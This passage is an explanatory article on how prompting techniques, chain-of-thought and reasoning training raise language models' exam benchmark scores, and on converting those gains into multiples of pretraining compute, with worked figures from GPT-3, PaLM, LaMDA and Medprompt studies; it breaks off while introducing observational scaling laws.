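# How prompting, instruction tuning and reasoning change language models' exam scores at fixed pretraining compute

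## Exam scores, training compute and how a shift is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numerical weights inside it) until its predictions improve. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Researchers compare models largely through exam benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, scored by the percentage answered correctly. Scores tend to rise with the computation spent on pretraining. They can also rise afterward, when someone rewrites the prompt, trains the model a little further on chosen examples, or lets it write at length before it answers. Quantifying such a gain requires the exams, a measure of training computation, and a way to convert exam points into multiples of that computation.

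### The exams

The broadest of the exams is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many are practice questions for real examinations. Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 43.9%. The researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so it did not have to write anything.

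The two standard mathematics sets have no answer options, so guessing earns close to nothing. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, roughly 1,000 of which form the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and only the final number counts. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems contain breaking errors, so the highest practical score is slightly below 100%.

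MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each labelled with a difficulty from 1 to 5, and 5,000 of them are reserved for testing. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, uses only the level 5 problems on its benchmarking hub, so a "MATH" score may refer to the whole test or to its hardest part.

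GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who hold or are pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders who spent over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access scored 34%. Most researchers now report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Chance is again 25%. The 65% is for the full set, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports it for Diamond. An expert score on Diamond has little meaning because the selection removed every question that either of those two experts got wrong.

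AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for school students that AI researchers also use to test models. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs it, each paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The MAA sets two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, for a total of 30 questions. AIME problems are level 5 on the difficulty scale used by the MATH benchmark.

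Most of these exams no longer separate the leading models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and says the same of many classic benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. They remain useful for comparing one model with itself before and after a change, provided the test set-up stays the same. Epoch AI warns that choices at every stage of testing make any two evaluation scores hard to compare, and even a trivial choice can matter a good deal. On Epoch AI's hub, for example, a GPQA Diamond answer in the wrong format earns no credit, so a model can score below the 25% expected from guessing. Teaching such a model to format its answers raises its score without improving its scientific knowledge.

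### Pretraining compute and the score curve

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. For transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, another four.

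GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives its training data as 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta, trained on a trillion tokens, used 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. The LLaMA model has about a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters but used about a quarter of its compute, so parameter counts are a poor proxy for compute unless the models were trained on the same amount of text.

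Compute varies by factors of thousands between models, so researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. Plotting accuracy against log compute gives the score curve. A straight line often fits the middle of the curve well enough, and its slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and does not fall below chance for a model that formats its answers properly. GPT-3's results on MMLU show the curve flattening near chance. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the 175-billion version scored 43.9%. A straight line through all four points would fit poorly, which is why such a line is fitted only to scores above chance.

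An S-curve takes in both bends. With a chance level c, one can write accuracy as

A = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

which runs flat near chance, climbs most steeply halfway between chance and 100%, and flattens again near the top. The constant b sets the steepness and a the horizontal position. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use this logistic form for benchmark errors, following earlier work that had found it to fit.

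Two early papers extended the straight line to estimate how large a model would have to be to reach a given score. Cobbe and colleagues, who called their own extrapolation naive, estimated that fine-tuned GPT-3 models would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that reaching 40% on MATH would take around 10³⁵ parameters, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms. Models have since saturated exams of this kind at far smaller sizes. The arithmetic was sound, but it relied on the assumption that only size would change, and other factors changed too.

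Even when the prompt stays the same, the relationship between training compute and score depends on the model family, meaning a set of models that one developer trained by much the same recipe at different sizes. Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families, excluding tuned models from this analysis to avoid the complications of tuning. A single underlying factor, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family, this factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a fit (R²) above 0.9. The lines differed between families because some recipes produce more capability than others from the same amount of compute.

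### Sideways shifts, steeper slopes and higher ceilings

Suppose a technique raises a model's score. What that implies for other models depends on how it alters the whole curve.

A sideways shift means that, with the technique, every model scores what a model without it would score with, say, five times the pretraining compute. This factor is the same for small and large models, so the score is still a function of compute once compute is multiplied by the factor.

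A change of slope means larger models gain more (or less) from a technique than smaller ones. On an invented exam, base models score 20% at 10²² FLOP and gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, while treated models start from the same 20% and gain 15. At 10²³ FLOP the treated model leads by 5 points, and a base model would need 3.2 times the compute to match it. At 10²⁴ the lead is 10 points, equivalent to 10 times the compute, and at 10²⁵ it is 15 points, equivalent to 32 times. No single compute multiple describes this technique, and measuring it on small models understates its effect on large ones.

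A treatment can also raise the score at which models level off. If untreated models level off at 60% however much compute is used to pretrain them, and treated models reach 80%, then no amount of extra pretraining would bring the untreated models to 80%. Any compute multiple quoted for that difference comes from extrapolating the untreated models' trend beyond the range where it holds.

The three are hard to tell apart with only two or three model sizes, which is all that many papers test. On an S-curve, even a pure sideways shift produces unequal gains in points, small at both ends and large in the middle, so it can look like a change of slope.

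### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common currency for techniques whose results appear on different exams. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. The training should be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller budget would have reached p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
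3. Estimate the compute C′ that an optimally trained model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The third step can change the result considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose a technique adds 7 points. If accuracy on the exam rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is equivalent to using 10^0.7, or about 5 times, the compute. If accuracy rises 20 points per tenfold increase, the same gain is equivalent to 10^0.35, or about 2.2 times, the compute. The estimates differ only because the exam responds differently to pretraining. The starting score also matters. On an S-curve with no chance level that climbs 10 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, going from 50% to 57% is equivalent to about 5 times the compute, but going from 90% to 97% is equivalent to roughly 1,600 times.

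Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results rather than running experiments. Most of their estimates are lower bounds. If a small model with the technique beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. On GSM8K, for instance, Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the most promising one. Together, the two models beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem, so the gain is above 26.

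The survey dates from 2023, before the first reasoning models and before anyone had fitted scaling laws to their reinforcement learning, so its figures are dated. Most of the techniques it covers improved scores as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for them typically used under 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and in some cases under 0.01%, with a few exceptions such as retraining Google's PaLM on scientific text, which used 10%. The techniques varied far more in how much they added to inference compute, the computation used to answer questions. Some added none, while the verifier multiplied it by about 200. Compute-equivalent gain leaves out inference compute, since C and C′ both refer to training alone.

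Davidson and colleagues place little confidence in any single estimate, with good reason. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to choose exams on which it does well, and a gain on one exam need not carry over to another. InstructGPT, a GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human demonstrations and ratings, showed a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute when human raters judged how well it followed instructions, but no gain on many ordinary language benchmarks. The baseline can also be weak. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for reasoning steps before the answer, gave the PaLM models a gain equivalent to about 9 times the training compute on GSM8K, but the largest PaLM had been trained on too little text for its size, and a better-trained baseline would have narrowed the gap. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic's models, on mostly less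 mathematical exams, they got a factor of 1.2 on MMLU and no reliable figure above 2.

The most extreme estimate is for Minerva, a version of PaLM retrained on scientific text. Combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most frequent answer, the retraining was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6 on GSM8K and by 1,200,000 on MATH. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute them to the straight-line fit used to calculate them. MATH scores barely moved with scale in those years, which also led to the forecast of 10³⁵ parameters. Dividing a real improvement by a slope near zero gives an enormous multiple, so a very large compute-equivalent gain often reflects how little pretraining helped on that exam.

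Because the gain can depend on scale, it matters whether we measure how much more compute an untreated model needs to match a treated one, or how much less a treated model needs to match an untreated one. The two measures agree for a sideways shift but differ in the invented example with unequal slopes. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the treated model there scores as if it had 10 times the compute, but a treated model needs only 4.6 times less compute to match an untreated model at 10²⁴ FLOP. We also can't simply multiply the gains from several techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when techniques are combined on one task, though they had too few studies to test this.

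### Sampling error on short exams

All of this assumes the scores are accurate, and on a short exam they may not be. If we treat the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, and a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, the exams compare as follows.

| Exam | Test questions | Value of one question (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) |
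|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K | about 1,000 | 0.1 | about 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME I and II | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |

A model that scores 50% on the 30 AIME questions of one year could plausibly have an underlying accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%. Human baselines are also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues tested each participant on 20 MATH problems. Scores ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 40% score has a standard error of 11 points.

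Evaluators reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores, which estimates pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Averaging reduces only the error that comes from variation between answers to the same question. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question on a 30-question exam, taking 64 samples per question cuts the standard error from 9.1 points to 1.1. If it always solves half the questions and never solves the others, extra samples don't help, because all the uncertainty comes from which 30 questions the examiners chose. Real models fall between these cases. When two models take the same exam, the choice of questions affects both scores in a similar way to some extent, so the difference between them is usually known more precisely than either score.

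Pass@1 differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has a pass@10 of 89% on it if the samples are independent, but picking out the correct answer requires the answer key. Majority voting doesn't require the key, so it gives a score that a candidate could obtain in an exam. Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. As Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model on the same problems, its accuracy with one guess continued to rise, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply.

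Sampling error in an exam score carries over to the compute-equivalent gain estimated from it. If scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, one standard error on AIME corresponds to a factor of about 8 in compute, so a single run of the exam cannot reliably detect a technique equivalent to using 5 times as much compute.

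## Worked examples in the prompt: GPT-3 and GPT-4

The cheapest way to raise a finished model's score is to show it a few solved questions before the one it has to answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, built their tests around this method, known as few-shot prompting. A short prompt of this kind, with two solved questions, might read:

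```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth
Answer: C

What is the Sun mostly made of?
(A) Hydrogen (B) Iron (C) Oxygen (D) Carbon
Answer: A

Which of these is a dwarf planet?
(A) Neptune (B) Pluto (C) Saturn (D) Titan
Answer:
```

A base model only continues text. Without the two solved questions, it might continue with "Pluto", a remark about the question, or another question. After two single-letter answers, a letter is by far the most likely next token. The examples also show the answer labels, the subject and the difficulty of the questions. They rarely contain the fact needed to answer the last question.

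Unlike fine-tuning, putting worked examples in the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The examples affect the answer only because the model computes each prediction from all the text before it, so they have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. A prompt with instructions but no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a single example is called one-shot. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks.

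Worked examples in the prompt add nothing to training compute, but the model has to process a longer prompt for every question. In three cases that Davidson and colleagues examined, inference compute rose by a factor of between 5 and 50. The compute per question is still tiny next to pretraining. At two operations per parameter per token, the largest GPT-3 uses about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to process a full 2,048-token prompt. It could process about 440 million such prompts before using as much compute as its training did.

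Prompt format can greatly affect scores on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer must be exactly one word, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and included several solved ones in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 scored 86.4% this way, up from 76.2% with no examples. With only one solved exercise, its score fell to 72.5%, perhaps because one example was too few to make the pattern clear. The smallest version fell from 42.7% to 22.0% even with the full set of examples.

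### GPT-3 by size

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The table gives the accuracy Brown and colleagues reported for six of them on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, where the model writes answers to factual questions, and on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science exam for schoolchildren.

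| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | WebQuestions, zero-shot | WebQuestions, few-shot | ARC-Easy, zero-shot | ARC-Easy, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 5.5% | 43.6% | 42.7% |
| 350 million | 7.6% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 46.5% | 51.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7% | 32.1% | 4.6% | 19.6% | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3% | 42.3% | 7.9% | 24.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
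| 13 billion | 41.8% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 33.5% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| 175 billion | 64.3% | 71.2% | 14.4% | 41.5% | 68.8% | 70.1% |

On WebQuestions, the examples clearly steepened the curve. The smallest model with examples scored between the 1.3-billion and 2.7-billion models without them, so the examples had the same effect as 10 to 22 times the compute. The 1.3-billion model with examples beat the 175-billion model without them, which raises that factor to more than 130. If the examples had only shifted the curve sideways, the factor would have been the same at both sizes. On TriviaQA, the factor also grew, from under 3 for the smallest model to nearly 5 at 2.7 billion parameters, but the gain in points peaked at 13 billion and then fell by more than half. On ARC-Easy, the gain was a fairly steady 4 to 5 points for the mid-sized models and almost zero for the smallest and largest.

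Across 42 benchmarks, average few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at learning from examples, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. Overall, examples in the prompt seem to steepen the rise in accuracy with size, but no single multiple describes their effect.

On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored near chance with or without examples. Examples show that the answer should be a letter, but that is of little use to a model that can't pick the right one. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9% with five examples and about 37.7% with none, and its accuracy rose with each increase in the number of examples.

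Using the same GPT-3 results, Davidson and colleagues estimated that few-shot prompting gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. A 6.7-billion-parameter model given one or more examples beat the 175-billion-parameter model given none. They estimated a gain of only about 2 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and PhysicalQA, which tests physical common sense.

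The estimates at both ends of that range need qualifying. One part of SuperGLUE asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would earn 50%, but GPT-3 scored 0% without examples at every size because it did not answer in the expected form. More pretraining did not fix this, so the failure inflates the SuperGLUE multiple, much as the flat trend on MATH inflated Minerva's. The PhysicalQA estimate compares prompts containing several examples with prompts containing one. Compared with no examples, the factor falls below 2, because the 13-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% with none, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored only 77.8% with several.

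### The order of the examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the order of the examples in a prompt could greatly change GPT-3's accuracy, which would be surprising if examples mostly tell the model what kind of answer to give. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model four labelled examples from SST-2, a test of classifying text as positive or negative, and tried all 24 orders. They did this for ten different sets of examples. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time.

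The model tended to favor labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test items negative, although half were positive. It also preferred words that are common in ordinary text. On a test with 14 possible topics, giving the model one example instead of none cut average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, largely because it kept repeating that example's label.

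Zhao and colleagues could correct much of this without retraining. They replaced the test item with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative, and recorded the probability the model gave each label. For one prompt, it gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. They then divided the probabilities for each real item by these baseline values and chose the label with the larger result. An item with 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative" scores 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". The correction took almost no extra computation and raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks, because the model could already tell many of the items apart but the prompt had shifted the threshold between the labels.

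The gain from few-shot prompting therefore depends partly on which examples the tester chose. Brown and colleagues drew new examples at random for each question, which averages out much of the luck. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same five for every question in a subject, so a bad set affects the whole subject, though these effects partly cancel out across the 57 subjects. The 39-point swing came from a small model on a two-label test. Larger models and more examples did not reliably remove the variation, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that changing the format of MMLU questions often made little difference to GPT-3's accuracy.

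### Medprompt: GPT-4 on medical licensing questions

By 2023, researchers were choosing examples much more deliberately. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure called Medprompt in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* and tested it mainly on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Without being retrained on medical text, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples and 90.2% with Medprompt.

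Before the exam, GPT-4 works through a separate set of training questions, writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and an answer to each. The program discards every question that GPT-4 gets wrong, on the assumption that the reasoning can't be trusted. It converts each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.

For each test question, the program finds the five most similar stored questions and puts them in the prompt along with GPT-4's reasoning for each. A question about a kidney disorder tends to bring up other questions about kidneys. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program chooses the final answer by majority vote. Shuffling the options counters a tendency to prefer certain positions, such as option A, regardless of content.

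Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time on MedQA. Written reasoning contributed 3.4 points, the few-shot examples 2.2, and voting over shuffled options another 2.2. Because the parts overlap, these gains depend on the order in which they were added, and the researchers call the figures reasonable approximations. In a separate comparison with five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% with reasoning written by clinicians. GPT-4's explanations were longer and broke the problem into smaller steps.

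The researchers had also set aside a fifth of each dataset until they finished designing the prompt. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those unseen questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not tuned it to the test. On exams in non-medical subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy, it scored an average of 7.3 points higher than zero-shot prompting. Increasing the prompt to 20 examples and 11 votes raised the MedQA score only from 90.2% to 90.6%, or by about five questions.

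Some of the 8.8-point gain may come from a change of model rather than from prompting. In a later paper, the same group states that the original Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, whereas the 81.4% score came from the first release of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, so there is no good way to convert the gain into a compute multiple.

### Examples and reasoning models

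That later paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), repeated the exercise with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. Adding five examples lowered the score by more than it varied across three repeated runs. On the other medical exams, examples had a neutral or negative effect on average. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and voting helped on every exam.

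OpenAI had advised users that too much added context could hurt o1-preview's performance. Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples may have confused the model, but they could not check because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. MedQA was also poorly suited to showing an improvement, because a score of 96.0% leaves about 51 wrong answers, some of them on questions with faulty answer keys. The examples could therefore lower the score much more than they could raise it.

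Careful prompting still raised the scores of models without such training. GPT-4o, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 88% on MedQA with ordinary few-shot prompting, and the whole test cost roughly $5 to run. Medprompt raised the score to about 92% and the cost to roughly $50.

More recent results suggest that the effect of worked examples depends at least as much on the task as on the type of model. In *Absurd World* (2026), examples lowered nearly every model's accuracy on reasoning puzzles set in altered versions of the real world. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the puzzle. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no reasoning training, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. Examples can therefore hurt models without reasoning training too, and on these puzzles the reasoning models lost less accuracy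 than many others.

Examples can still help a lot with sorting text into categories. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which covers 12 models, examples added an average of 23.9 points on news classification but only 3.4 on legal text. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, got worse on both, so examples can hurt a particular model even when they help on average.

Current commercial models also benefit from examples of a pattern they could not know in advance. One experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses fruit names for points in a network and asks the model to name the point two steps to the right. The researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting and limited answers to 16 tokens. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80%, and the stronger models gained substantially from examples.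 The models had almost no room to work out the pattern in writing, so examples might matter less to them at full reasoning effort.

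## Step-by-step prompting: PaLM on mathematics problems

The worked examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt give each question and its answer but leave out the working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working and found that large models then solved far more mathematics problems. A standard prompt with one example, adapted from their paper, looks like this:

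```
Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each.
How many balls does he have?
Answer: The answer is 11.
```

Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.
How many apples does it have?
Answer:
```

The chain-of-thought version changes only the first answer:

```
Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each.
How many balls does he have?
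Answer: Roger starts with 5 balls. Two cans of 3 hold 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11.
The answer is 11.

Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.
How many apples does it have?
Answer:
```

In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27 after the standard prompt. After the second prompt, it writes that 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, adds 6, and answers 9. Writing out the steps lets the model use the 3 it has already written, instead of having to do all the arithmetic before it produces its first token. It also gives longer problems more computation, because they take more steps.

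Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four sets of word problems, including GSM8K. For a fifth set, which was multiple-choice, they took four examples from the set's training data. They tested five model families: PaLM, LaMDA and UL2 from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI. They did not retrain any of the models.

Step-by-step prompting adds inference compute. A 100-token solution from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate, 20 times as much as a five-token answer. Processing the examples in the prompt can take more compute than generating the solution. A prompt that fills the 1,024 tokens available in these experiments takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to process.

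### Gains by model size

Wei and colleagues reported these GSM8K scores for the three families that they tested at several sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
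| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost accuracy. The smallest PaLM answered only about 10 fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly, which is within sampling error, but losses in all seven models are unlikely to be due to chance. Small models wrote fluent reasoning that did not make sense. They often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer that the scoring program could read, so some of the loss is due to formatting.

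Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but their results fit that threshold loosely. With chain of thought, PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA at 137 billion gained a quarter as many points as GPT-3 did at 175 billion. OpenAI had probably already tuned the GPT-3 versions to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

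Chain of thought clearly steepened PaLM's curve. The model's score rose about 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters with the standard prompt, and about 29 with chain of thought. If chain of thought had only shifted the curve sideways, it would have multiplied the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) by the same factor at every size, as long as guessing earns no points. Instead, it multiplied them by 0.8 at 8 billion parameters, 4.0 at 62 billion and 6.1 at 540 billion.

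No single compute multiple can describe the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM with chain of thought beat the 540-billion model without it. The ratio of their sizes matches the gain of about 9 that Davidson and colleagues gave for PaLM, but this is a lower bound. If PaLM's standard-prompt scores had continued along the same S-curve, matching the 62-billion model's chain-of-thought score would have taken a model about 60 times as large. For the 540-billion model, the factor is nearly 200. Both estimates extend a curve through three points far beyond the largest PaLM, so neither is reliable on its own, but the factor appears to grow with model size.

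Step-by-step prompting also helped more on harder problems. On single-step problems from MAWPS, an easier collection, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt. On MAWPS's multi-step problems, step-by-step prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. The model's 56.9% on GSM8K narrowly beat the previous best of 55%, from the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier.

### What the written steps contribute

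Wei and colleagues used LaMDA 137B to test three other explanations for the gain. The model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 14.3% with chain of thought.

LaMDA was also given examples that showed only an equation and then the answer, to test whether the steps help only by leading the model to the right equation. It scored 5.4% on GSM8K. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more points in the next 20. LaMDA's equation took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and LaMDA then miscalculated the result. When it wrote out its reasoning in sentences, it worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. On ASDiv, a set of simpler problems, LaMDA scored 45.9% with equations alone, 46.6% with full reasoning and 40.1% with the standard prompt. The equation is therefore enough when a problem's wording translates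 easily into one, but GSM8K's wording often does not.

The extra tokens might also help by giving the model more computation. To test this, the researchers had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed. It scored 6.4%, so that much extra computation did not help without content. The test is weaker than it looks because an equation is much shorter than a full written solution and nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots.

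A third possibility is that reasoning in the examples helps the model draw on relevant knowledge. If so, the reasoning should work just as well after the answer, but LaMDA scored 6.1% with it there. The benefit therefore depends on the model writing out the steps before it answers. The result is even clearer on a toy task, joining the last letters of two names, where LaMDA scored 5.8% with the standard prompt, 77.5% with chain of thought, 7.2% with dots and 0% with the reasoning after the answer.

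Who wrote the examples mattered less than whether they contained reasoning. Two other researchers wrote their own solutions, a third version was deliberately terse, and three more sets came from GSM8K's crowd workers. LaMDA scored between 11.1% and 17.6% with these examples, well above the 6.5% it scored with examples that had no reasoning. Reordering the examples changed the score by about 0.4 points, much less than the swings that Zhao and colleagues found in classification. Some tasks were more sensitive to who wrote the examples. On a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's.

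Faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer, so the researchers read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions that ended in the right number. Nearly all of them were sound. The paper's main text counts two that were right by coincidence, and its appendix counts one. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go inside to eat, and the question is how many remain. LaMDA calculated that each group had 12 penguins and gave that as its answer without subtracting either group from 36, but 12 is also the number that remain.

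Among 50 solutions with wrong answers, 23 had only minor errors. Four had only arithmetic mistakes, eight had a wrong number in an equation, and eleven lacked one step. The other 27 had major errors, mostly from misunderstanding the problem. Better arithmetic would therefore have fixed few of them, and passing the equations to a calculator raised LaMDA's score only to 17.8% and the largest PaLM's to 58.6%. In a separate sample of 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, 20 were misunderstandings and 18 were missing steps. The 540-billion-parameter model solved many of these problems.

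Models rarely get GSM8K problems right by luck, partly because they have to produce a number. Wei and colleagues found lucky answers much more common on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so a correct answer on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

### Predicting the gain from other benchmarks

With only three to five model sizes, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden threshold. Ruan and colleagues addressed this by pooling models from many families, an approach they call observational scaling laws. Training compute isn't directly comparable between families, so they put a measure of capability between compute and the exam score. The method has four steps:

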